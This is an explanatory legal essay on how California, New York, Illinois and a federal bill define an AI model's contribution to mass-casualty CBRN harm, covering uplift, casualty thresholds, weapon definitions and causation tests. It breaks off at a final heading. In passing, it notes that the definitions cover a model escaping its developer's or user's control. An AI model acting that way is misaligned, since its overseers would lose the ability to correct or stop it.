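# How laws define an AI model's contribution to mass-casualty weapons harm

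## What these laws are and what their definitions decide

Several American laws and bills on advanced artificial intelligence define when an AI model has contributed, or could contribute, to a mass-casualty attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. California's legislature passed such a bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A year later the state enacted a milder law, SB 53. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the House of Representatives. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, contained an earlier definition, and the European Union's AI Act addresses similar dangers under the term "systemic risk".

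The state laws enacted so far apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. These models can answer questions on almost any subject, including chemistry and microbiology. Legislators therefore had to decide how good an answer must be, and how much difference it must make to an attacker, before the developer has any legal duty.

### Uplift and the counterfactual baseline

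Researchers call the quantity at issue *uplift*: the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using an AI model, compared with not having it. A harmless case shows how the comparison works. Suppose a man's washing machine has stopped draining. He owns the manual, he can search the web and he has a free weekend, and left to himself he has a 40 per cent chance of mending it. A chatbot looks at his photographs and tells him which filter to open, and his chance rises to 70 per cent. The chatbot's uplift is the difference, 30 percentage points:

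*uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)*

The 40 per cent is the *counterfactual baseline*, what the person could have done without the model. Small changes to the story can change it a lot, even though the chatbot's answer stays the same. A professional repairer starts at 98 per cent, so the advice barely helps her. If the man has lost the manual and his internet connection is down, he might start at 10 per cent and gain 60 points. If the manual has the same instruction on its first page, the chatbot may have saved him only ten minutes.

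A research team can qualify its findings by reporting whom it tested, what resources those people had and how wide the error bars are. Legislators have a harder job, because a legal duty either applies or does not, and the company that owes it needs to know before it releases the model. The word "contributed" alone covers almost everything an attacker uses, including a word processor, while "caused", on a narrow reading, covers almost nothing, since a person usually acts between the model's answer and the attack. So drafters add qualifiers such as "materially" and "expert-level", and exclude information the attacker could have found without the model.

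The definitions in SB 1047 and SB 53 do not contain the word "uplift", but their exceptions set a rough baseline. The vetoed SB 1047 did not count harm from information "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). This test is cruder than the uplift calculation above, because it compares pieces of information rather than a person's chances of success.

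### Five instruments and their status

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and negotiated a "chapter amendment" with lawmakers, a statute that revises a law just passed, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced SB 1047's term, "critical harm", with SB 53's term, "catastrophic risk". Morrison Foerster's client alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states now define the term in the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois wording "virtually identical". The federal bill is at the earliest stage. LegiScan's bill-tracking entry *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it was introduced and referred to two House committees on 23 July 2026.

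| Instrument | Status | Effective date | Duty that its definition triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Passed the legislature in 2024; the governor vetoed it that year | None | Keep a model out of use and off the market if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm; before release, assess that risk and put safeguards in place |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Assess catastrophic risk, publish a framework and summaries of the results, report incidents within 15 days |
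| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed 19 December 2025; rewritten by the chapter amendment of 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, with 72 hours for incident reports and a disclosure statement on ownership |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Much the same as the RAISE Act, plus a yearly independent audit |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, federal) | Introduced 23 July 2026; not enacted | None; frameworks and first audits would fall due a year after enactment at the earliest | Publish a framework, undergo audits, report incidents; obey a federal order to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |

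### The parts of SB 53's definition

Three states now share SB 53's definition almost word for word, and the federal bill uses most of it, so the wording is worth reading closely. The definition, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has five parts: a risk, a contribution, a harm, a type of conduct and a set of exclusions.

The *risk* part of the definition requires "a foreseeable and material risk", so it can be met before anyone is hurt. It excludes dangers too remote to foresee or too slight to matter. The risk must also come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Storing a model on a company's servers can therefore create a qualifying risk before any customer has used it, for instance because a thief might copy it.

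The next element is the *contribution*. The developer's activity must be one that "will materially contribute to" the harm, though it need not be the only or main cause. SB 1047 had instead used "caused or materially enabled".

The *harm* part requires that at least 51 people die or suffer "serious injury", or that property damage exceeds $1 billion. Either result must arise from "a single incident".

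The fourth part, the *type of conduct*, limits the definition to three kinds of incident. In the first, the model provides "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon. In the second, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person committed it. In the third, it escapes the control of the developer or the user.

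The last part of the definition is the *exclusions*. A risk does not count if it comes from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks). The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Harm that arises when someone combines the model with other software is excluded if the model itself "did not materially contribute" to it.

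Help with a weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if the help is of expert quality, the developer's activity contributes materially to the deaths, and no exclusion applies. If a model gives an attacker a brilliant answer that he never uses, the contribution requirement isn't met. Translating a letter for him probably wouldn't meet the quality requirement, even if the letter turned out to matter a good deal.

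The definition doesn't put a number on how much difference the model must make. In the washing-machine story, "expert-level" describes the chatbot's advice and the exclusion for public information covers the manual, but no part of the definition fixes how far the owner's chances have to rise. That threshold is left to the word "materially". Either "materially" or "material" appears in all three places where the size of something matters (the risk, the contribution and the software exclusion). The Act's list of defined terms includes "model weight" and "property", but not "materially", "material" or "expert-level".

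### From a bar on release to a duty to disclose

SB 1047 and SB 53 contain similar definitions, but a reader who compared only those could miss how differently they operate.

Under SB 1047, the definition determined which models a developer could not release. Section 22603(c) prohibited a developer from making a covered model available for commercial or public use if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The same prohibition applied to the developer's own use of the model, except for training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. Before release, the developer also had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards.

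SB 53 has no equivalent of section 22603(c). Instead, the term "catastrophic risk" determines what a series of documents must cover. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that sets out how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and must summarise its assessments in a transparency report when it deploys a new model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models. If such a risk results in actual harm, the developer must report it as a critical safety incident.

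A developer could therefore assess a model, find a serious catastrophic risk, describe it accurately in the transparency report and release the model on the same day without breaching any of these provisions. SB 53 bars a release only if the developer's own framework does, because a large developer must "comply with" the framework it has published. If that framework contains a promise to withhold models above a certain level of danger, the state can enforce the promise, with penalties that Morrison Foerster put at up to one million dollars per violation.

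A badly drawn definition therefore has different effects under the two laws. Under SB 1047, a definition that was too broad could have kept a fairly harmless model from the public, and one that was too narrow would have let a dangerous model through. Under SB 53, a definition that is too broad means some extra testing and paperwork, and one that is too narrow leaves a danger that the developer never has to disclose. The wording probably matters less to the developer in a disclosure law like SB 53, but it may matter more to the public. SB 1047 also required someone to decide whether the risk was unreasonable. SB 53 leaves the equivalent step to the developer, which chooses the thresholds it will use to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities.

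Under the federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers would publish frameworks and undergo audits much as in Illinois. The very largest would also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. On a written finding of an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order, which could come before that finding is complete, would last at most 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding. The Secretary would have no authority to issue an order over a danger that falls outside the definition of "catastrophic risk".

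Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, welcomed the power to halt a deployment. But in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, its president, Brad Carson, objected that the bill lets the company make the first decision to release a dangerous model, based on its own weighing of costs and benefits. SB 1047 also left the first judgement to the developer, but a wrong judgement would itself have broken the law.

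### Which developers the definitions reach

None of this applies to a model below the size threshold, however much it might help an attacker. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 set the threshold at 10^26 operations and place the heavier duties on large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. SB 1047 used the same computing threshold but added a requirement that the model cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) on a large enough scale. The FRONTIER Act keeps the 10^26 threshold but measures revenue and spending over 36 months. It defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, and a very large developer as one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

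The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells little, which faces only the lighter duties under the states' revenue test. But the federal bill is less flexible in one way, since it would let officials raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and may need a separate law. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to review some definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. These include "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk".

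### Federal preemption after the 2026 midterms

Which of these definitions will govern depends partly on Congress, because a federal statute can preempt, or displace, state law. Attempts to override state AI laws began well before the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strike a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money. The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement that some state AI laws already conflict with federal rules. Broadband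 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these executive measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) denies that the president or the commission has the power to preempt state law.

The effort in Congress to preempt state AI laws began on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a long discussion draft. It proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills, and the part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act. Section 9 of that bill, as introduced, would bar states, with no time limit, from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI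 developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for businesses and people who only use AI, their protections for minors and their own purchasing rules.

California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not "new", because they already bind developers and are older than the federal act. But the sponsors' intention is plain enough, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets.

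Supporters of the FRONTIER Act wanted a single set of national rules. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), one co-sponsor, Scott Peters, contrasted the bill's uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork". On frontier safety, that argument is weaker than it sounds, because the three states that have legislated copied one another's definition and thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine describe the result as already a de facto national standard. The state laws do differ on deadlines, audits and whistleblower protections. Carson objected to the timing, because state rules would lapse at once while the federal market in private auditors would take years to build.

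*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined package. The midterm elections on 3 November then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. On 19 November Trahan released a new section-by-section summary that changes the clause to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal act would survive and weaker ones would be overridden. Ten days later Broadband Breakfast noted that she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. According to the same report, the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems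 that help to build their successors.

Public debate still partly concerns an outdated draft of the bill. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel in Washington on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia attacked the bill's three-year preemption as "a lifetime in AI". That limit comes from the June draft. The July bill would preempt indefinitely, and the November outline would spare the stronger state laws that Fiefia wants to protect. H.R. 9925 will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Trahan would then have to introduce her version as a new bill. By then the RAISE Act and SB 315 will have taken effect.

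Under a federal floor, someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective". Deadlines are easy to compare, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days, but definitions are not. SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, while the FRONTIER Act as introduced covers "assistance that is not publicly available". Simple but secret help would meet the federal definition and not California's. Expert coaching based on published facts might meet only California's, depending on how a court read the exclusion for public information that both texts contain. Because neither definition is broader in every case, a judge ranking them would first have to decide which kind of help is more dangerous.

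## How much harm counts, and from which weapons

The size of the harm is the easiest part of these definitions to compare, because most of them give a number. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), gave none for weapons. Under its final text, a CBRN weapon counted only if someone created or used it "in a manner that results in mass casualties", a phrase the bill did not define. An earlier draft, summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, used the same phrase, and the legislature did not add a figure before the final text.

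The phrase "mass casualty" has no settled meaning. One U.S. federal statute defines a "mass killing" as three or more killings in a single incident. Emergency planners call an incident mass-casualty when the injured overwhelm local hospitals. That might take a dozen patients in a rural county and several hundred in Los Angeles.

SB 1047 set a $500 million damage threshold, but only for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and for crimes that a model commits with little human supervision. If someone had contaminated an empty business district with radioactive material, hurting nobody but causing $20 billion in clean-up costs, the attack would have fallen outside the weapons clause. The state would have had to rely on a catch-all clause for "other grave harms" of "comparable severity".

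New York's legislature chose numbers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as first passed, required the death or serious injury of "one hundred or more people" or at least $1 billion in damage. SB 53's figures, more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, also appear in the amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and in the FRONTIER Act. (The EU's AI Act has no casualty number.)

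These laws count a serious injury the same as a death, so 51 people who recover after a month in hospital count as much as 51 dead. SB 53's definitions do not include "serious injury". Summaries of the law often get the threshold wrong. A California Assembly committee described it as "more than 50 deaths", leaving out the injured. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, calls California's threshold "higher" than New York's original one, although California's is more than 50 people and New York's was 100.

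The first RAISE Act counted damage to "rights in money or property", while SB 53 counts "damage to, or loss of, property" and excludes any fall in the value of shares. Under SB 53, a panic that wiped $100 billion off the stock market would therefore not count by itself. It is less clear whether the income a port lost during a six-month closure would count. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar figures each year with inflation. SB 53's definition has no such adjustment, so its billion-dollar threshold will become easier to reach as prices rise.

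### How SB 53 went from 100 people to 50

The 8 July 2025 draft of SB 53 required harm to "more than 100 people" from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reported that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the text "a working draft" that would change in response to feedback. By 5 September the number had fallen to 50, and the words "scheme, or course of conduct" had been removed.

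The lower casualty number covers smaller attacks, while the shorter phrase excludes campaigns made up of several attacks. The committee's next analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists thirteen ways the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". These include cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing independent audits. The list doesn't mention the lower casualty number, which is hard to describe as a concession to industry.

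Wiener's side may have accepted the single-incident rule in exchange for the lower number, but that is a guess. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics took part in the talks. Wiener told the newspaper that he could not recall many of the details, and his staff said they were "unable to answer" its questions about the reasons for the amendments. Legislators had little time to ask about those reasons, since LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates the last amendment to 5 September and the final votes to 12 and 13 September.

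### Five releases that injure 20 people each

Suppose a group makes a chemical weapon with a model's help and releases it in five towns over two months. Each release seriously injures 20 people. Nobody dies, and property damage is small. The table compares this campaign with a single release that seriously injures 60 people. It covers only the size of the harm, on the assumption that every other part of each definition is met.

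| Wording | Five releases, 20 people injured in each | One release, 60 people injured |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Probably enough, but "mass casualties" is undefined | Probably enough, with the same doubt |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Enough: the total is exactly 100 | Not enough |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Not enough: one person short of "more than 100" | Not enough |
| SB 53 as enacted; amended RAISE Act; FRONTIER Act | Not enough, unless a court treats the releases as one incident | Enough |

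None of the laws in the last row defines "single incident". Insurance law shows how hard it can be to count incidents. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and his insurers spent years in court over whether two aircraft strikes, about 17 minutes apart, were one "occurrence" or two. Billions of dollars depended on the answer, which differed between insurers because their policies were worded differently. Five releases over two months look much more like separate incidents than those two strikes did.

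Whether the harm from a contagious disease counts could depend, oddly, on who carries it between towns. If attackers release a pathogen in one town and travellers carry it to four others, a court could easily treat this as one incident with 100 victims, because a single act started it. If the attackers take the pathogen to the other four towns themselves, the same 100 people may fall ill in five incidents, none large enough to count.

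The single-incident rule probably matters less before a model's release than after an attack. Before release, a developer has to assess whether the model could help someone harm more than 50 people at once, and a group able to injure 20 people in each of five attacks could often do that too. After an attack, the rule helps determine whether the developer has an incident to report.

### "Foreseeable and material risk"

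The 50-person threshold sets how large an attack must be. SB 53 and the laws modelled on it also require a "foreseeable and material risk" of such an attack, but they don't specify how likely it must be.

In negligence law, harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated that kind of harm. A developer would struggle to argue that biological misuse was unforeseeable, because the legislature's findings in SB 53 (in AGORA's copy) name "biological attacks" among the dangers of advanced AI. Whether a risk is covered therefore depends mostly on whether it is "material".

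Take two models. Testers conclude that the first has a 50 per cent chance of contributing to an attack that seriously injures 60 people. The second has a one-in-10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000. Multiplying probability by size gives the expected harm:

*first model: 0.5 × 60 = 30 people*

*second model: 0.0001 × 100,000 = 10 people*

Both attacks pass the threshold, even with an expected harm of 10 or 30, because the figure of 50 applies to the harm an attack would cause if it happened, not to the average. The first model's risk is surely material, but whether the second model's is depends on what "material" measures.

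Under one reading, only the probability that an attack will harm more than 50 people matters. A developer could then dismiss a one-in-10,000 chance as trivial, whether the attack would kill 51 people or 100,000. The structure of the definition gives this reading some support, since it addresses the size of the harm separately. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act also mentions "probability and magnitude" in its definition of acceptable risk mitigation, and its drafters could have put those words into the definition of "catastrophic risk" as well.

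The other reading considers probability and size together, as securities law does. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event such as a merger is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. The comparison is fair because SB 53 is also mainly a disclosure law. This reading seems better, because the narrower one could leave the deadliest attacks out of a law about catastrophes. But it still leaves unclear whether a risk of one in 10,000 is enough. The definition also doesn't set a time period, and a risk of one in 10,000 each year grows to about one in 1,000 over ten years.

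SB 1047's test was "unreasonable risk", which the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains as "a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". Courts have long experience with this standard. They commonly weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it, so both the 100,000 deaths and the price of a safeguard would have mattered. Under SB 53, the cost of precautions does not affect whether a risk is catastrophic.

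### What counts as a CBRN weapon

SB 1047, SB 53, both versions of the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all refer to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons without defining them. Definitions could come from three places in federal criminal law.

18 U.S.C. 178 defines a "biological agent" as a microorganism or infectious substance that can cause death or disease in people, animals or plants, or spoil food, water or materials. Section 175 of the same title makes it a crime to develop or possess such an agent "for use as a weapon", which includes any purpose other than protection, genuine research or another peaceful aim. Section 229F treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless the person intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose. Section 2332a defines "weapon of mass destruction" to include any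 weapon designed to release radiation at a level dangerous to human life.

Under the biological and chemical provisions, whether a substance counts as a weapon or a laboratory sample depends heavily on its purpose. The federal definitions also have no minimum number of victims, and they cover attacks on farms. A crop disease that destroyed more than $1 billion of wheat could meet SB 53's harm threshold if a court used the definitions in section 178. It would not have met SB 1047's weapons clause, which required mass casualties.

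Unlike the AI laws, Section 2332a also covers ordinary bombs and grenades. The truck bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 was a conventional explosive. If a model gave expert help with a similar bomb, SB 53's weapons clause would not apply, however many people died.

Courts don't have to use these federal definitions when they interpret state AI laws. A California judge might look first to section 11417 of the state's Penal Code, which defines a weapon of mass destruction to include the intentional release of industrial agents as a weapon.

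The Supreme Court also does not always apply a broad definition literally. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend, and over several months she spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend noticed most of the chemicals and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical-weapons statute, and she received a six-year prison sentence.

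In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices ruled in Bond's favour, even though section 229F, read literally, covered what she did. The chemicals were toxic and her purpose was not peaceful. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of the justices, noted that the literal definition would also cover a parent who considered killing the family goldfish with vinegar. He relied on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" and refused to read a federal statute as covering ordinary local crime unless Congress had clearly said so. Justice Scalia thought the definition plainly covered Bond, but that Congress had no power to punish her conduct.

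The casualty threshold keeps cases like Bond's out of the AI laws. Her case would also give a developer little help after a large attack, because the majority accepted that the federal chemical weapons statute reaches acts that could cause mass suffering. The majority's concern about federal power does not apply to a state's own statute, but its use of ordinary meaning could carry over to SB 53. If an attacker released a factory's stock of a toxic chemical and killed 60 people, some people would call it sabotage rather than a chemical weapons attack. A court would probably consider the chemical a weapon, given the attacker's purpose and the number of dead, but SB 53 does not settle the point.

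### Cyber weapons in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act adds a fifth kind of weapon by covering help with the development or release of a "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber weapon". The addition matters when a person writes destructive software with a model's help and launches it himself. That case falls outside SB 53's cyberattack clause, because the model did not act on its own, and outside its CBRN clause, because the software is not a CBRN weapon.

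California's SB 1047 covered "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and the July draft of SB 53 covered the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted version of SB 53 covers neither. The federal bill would cover some of this help, but only if it is not publicly available.

The bill does not define "cyber weapon", and ordinary usage is less help here than with nerve gas, because security teams test their own defences with the same break-in programs that criminals can use. A court could again look at purpose, as the biological and chemical statutes do. For these attacks, the billion-dollar test would matter more than the number of victims. White House officials estimated that NotPetya, a destructive program that spread in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide.

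### Arguments for and against a number

A numerical threshold for harm limits how officials can use the law. *Guide to SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with an imaginary governor who wants to shut down a chatbot over its rude posts about him. According to the post, the attorney general would have to show mass casualties, a weapon of mass destruction or $500 million in damage, and would probably lose. The argument fits SB 53 better than SB 1047, the bill it defends, because SB 1047 left "mass casualties" undefined and added the catch-all clause. Numerical thresholds also exclude ordinary crimes and give developers a definite standard to plan around.

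A law that sets an exact casualty number can still be unclear in other parts. The first RAISE Act set one, yet Governor Hochul objected that the act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Any numerical threshold also treats nearly identical attacks differently. An attack that kills exactly 50 people is outside SB 53, but one more serious injury brings it in. Legislators accept this for speed limits and tax bands. A more serious objection is that developers cannot observe casualties before they release a model. A test can show how accurately a model answers questions about a pathogen, but the number of victims would also depend on the attacker's skill, the location and how quickly doctors recognised the disease. The same answer might contribute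 to five deaths or 5,000. When large developers set their own capability thresholds under SB 53, they have to translate "more than 50 people" into a test result, and two companies can do so differently.

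## How much the model must contribute

Besides a casualty threshold for the attack, these laws set a threshold for how much of the attack's success has to come from the model. Between early 2024 and March 2026, legislators in California and New York tried six wordings for this second threshold and settled on "materially contribute". None of these laws defines "materially".

### SB 1047: from "significantly more difficult" to "materially enabled"

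The first versions of SB 1047 defined a model's "hazardous capability". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, a model had this capability if someone could use it to enable a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. The bill's main definition therefore included a comparison with the counterfactual baseline.

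In June another committee, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, took the comparison out. It objected in *SB 1047* (2024) that a robot could go on a stabbing spree and still fall outside the bill, because the robot's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife". The same reasoning applies to mass-casualty weapons. A skilled chemist who uses a model to save a few days could have made the weapon without it, so the harm might not count, however heavily he relied on the model.

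According to the committee, Wiener and the bill's sponsors had intended only to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee made this a separate exclusion and changed the main test to harms "caused or enabled by" a model. In CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, Wiener accepts the amendments, and LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) dates the new text to 20 June.

The word "enabled" sets no obvious minimum contribution, and by mid-August the bill said "caused or materially enabled". The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by supporters, defends this wording by pointing to ordinary tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful harm. Tort law would not hold that a developer had caused or materially enabled the harm if its model didn't help the criminal and he could have built a dangerous model just as easily from scratch.

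The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. The committee had deleted that comparison in June, but the summary brought it back in August as a prediction of how judges would read the new words. The prediction may be wrong, because "caused" already covers harm that would not have happened without the model. Courts try not to treat words in a statute as redundant, so "or materially enabled" should add something.

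It is unclear who asked for "materially". Anthropic (2024) sent the legislature a letter on 23 July headed "support if amended". Wiener said in Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry, but in that statement he did not connect "materially" with any of them. After the August changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a letter of 21 August that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but he still found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous" (quoted in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024).

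### New York's clause on the intervening human actor

Industry critics of SB 1047 thought that the person who misuses a model should be responsible for the attack. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with "the user who intended to do harm", and the start-up investor Y Combinator made the same argument in a letter that more than 100 start-ups signed. New York's drafters wrote a special rule for the attacker's role, which SB 1047 did not have.

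An early print of the RAISE Act on the New York State Senate's website covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's activities. If a human actor intervened, the harm counted only if those activities "made it substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict it. It is unclear whether "substantially" also applies to "more likely". If it doesn't, any increase in likelihood would be enough.

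The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 kept "caused or materially enabled" but replaced the rest with three conditions, and a harm had to meet all of them:

- the developer's activities were "a substantial factor in bringing about the harm";
- the attacker's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities;
- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

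The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, read this set of conditions as a way of telling developers that "if you trigger this provision you screwed up".

The word "probable" would have caused disputes, because the probability of an attack depends on whether one considers a single user or all of them. A developer could argue that hardly anyone builds weapons, so an attack by any given customer is very improbable. The attorney general could reply that among hundreds of millions of customers, somebody will probably try.

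The preventability condition resembles product liability law, under which an injured person often has to show that a safer design was feasible. But it could have perversely exempted the most dangerous models from the act's ban on deploying models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If no known safeguard stopped a model from helping attackers, the harm could not reasonably have been prevented, so it would not have been a "critical harm". A court could have avoided this result only by treating a decision to withhold the model as a "safety protocol". Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reverses the condition, describing it as a requirement that the harm could *not* have been reasonably prevented.

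The printed bill contains no explanation for the switch to three conditions. Mowshowitz reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz circulated a memo against the bill before the vote, but that doesn't show that the firm asked for this clause.

The next change came from the chapter amendment that Governor Hochul negotiated, which repealed the whole article and substituted California's definition, removing the three conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum had described California's standard as broader because it lacked them. So although the amendment mostly lightened developers' duties, it made the law broader if we consider only the contribution element. The amended text on the New York State Senate's website retains one part of the old approach, a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible. The act has no test for deciding when that argument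 succeeds.

California's SB 53 took the phrase "materially contribute" from an earlier state bill, SB 1047. In AGORA's copy of SB 1047, the phrase appears only in the exclusion for models combined with other software, while the main test uses "materially enabled". SB 53 uses "materially contribute" in its main test. This wording probably covers more, because enabling something usually means making it possible, whereas a person can contribute to something that would have happened anyway.

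### But-for cause and substantial factor

Courts have argued for more than a century about how much a defendant must have contributed to a harm. Their basic rule is the but-for test, under which conduct causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a night watchman went to an English hospital vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty sent him home without examining him, and he died of arsenic poisoning. The hospital had been negligent, but his widow lost her claim because the evidence showed he would have died even with prompt treatment.

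The but-for test gives an unacceptable result when two causes are each enough to do the damage. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither is a but-for cause, and the people who lit them both escape liability. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a case about merging fires, the Minnesota Supreme Court approved asking the jury instead whether the railway's fire was a material or substantial element in the damage.

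This became the substantial-factor test, which California uses for negligence generally. Under the state's standard jury instruction, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and it must be more than remote or trivial. In most cases, though, California judges also tell the jury that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so the test gives the same answer as the but-for test.

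New York courts use similar language, and they also have a rule for intervening actors. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a poorly protected roadworks site, splashing a worker with boiling enamel. New York's highest court let the verdict against the contractor stand. It held that a third person's act does not break the causal link if it is a normal or foreseeable consequence of the danger the defendant created. The RAISE Act as first passed was stricter, since it required a *probable* consequence.

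### Material contribution in *Bonnington*, *Fairchild* and *Clements*

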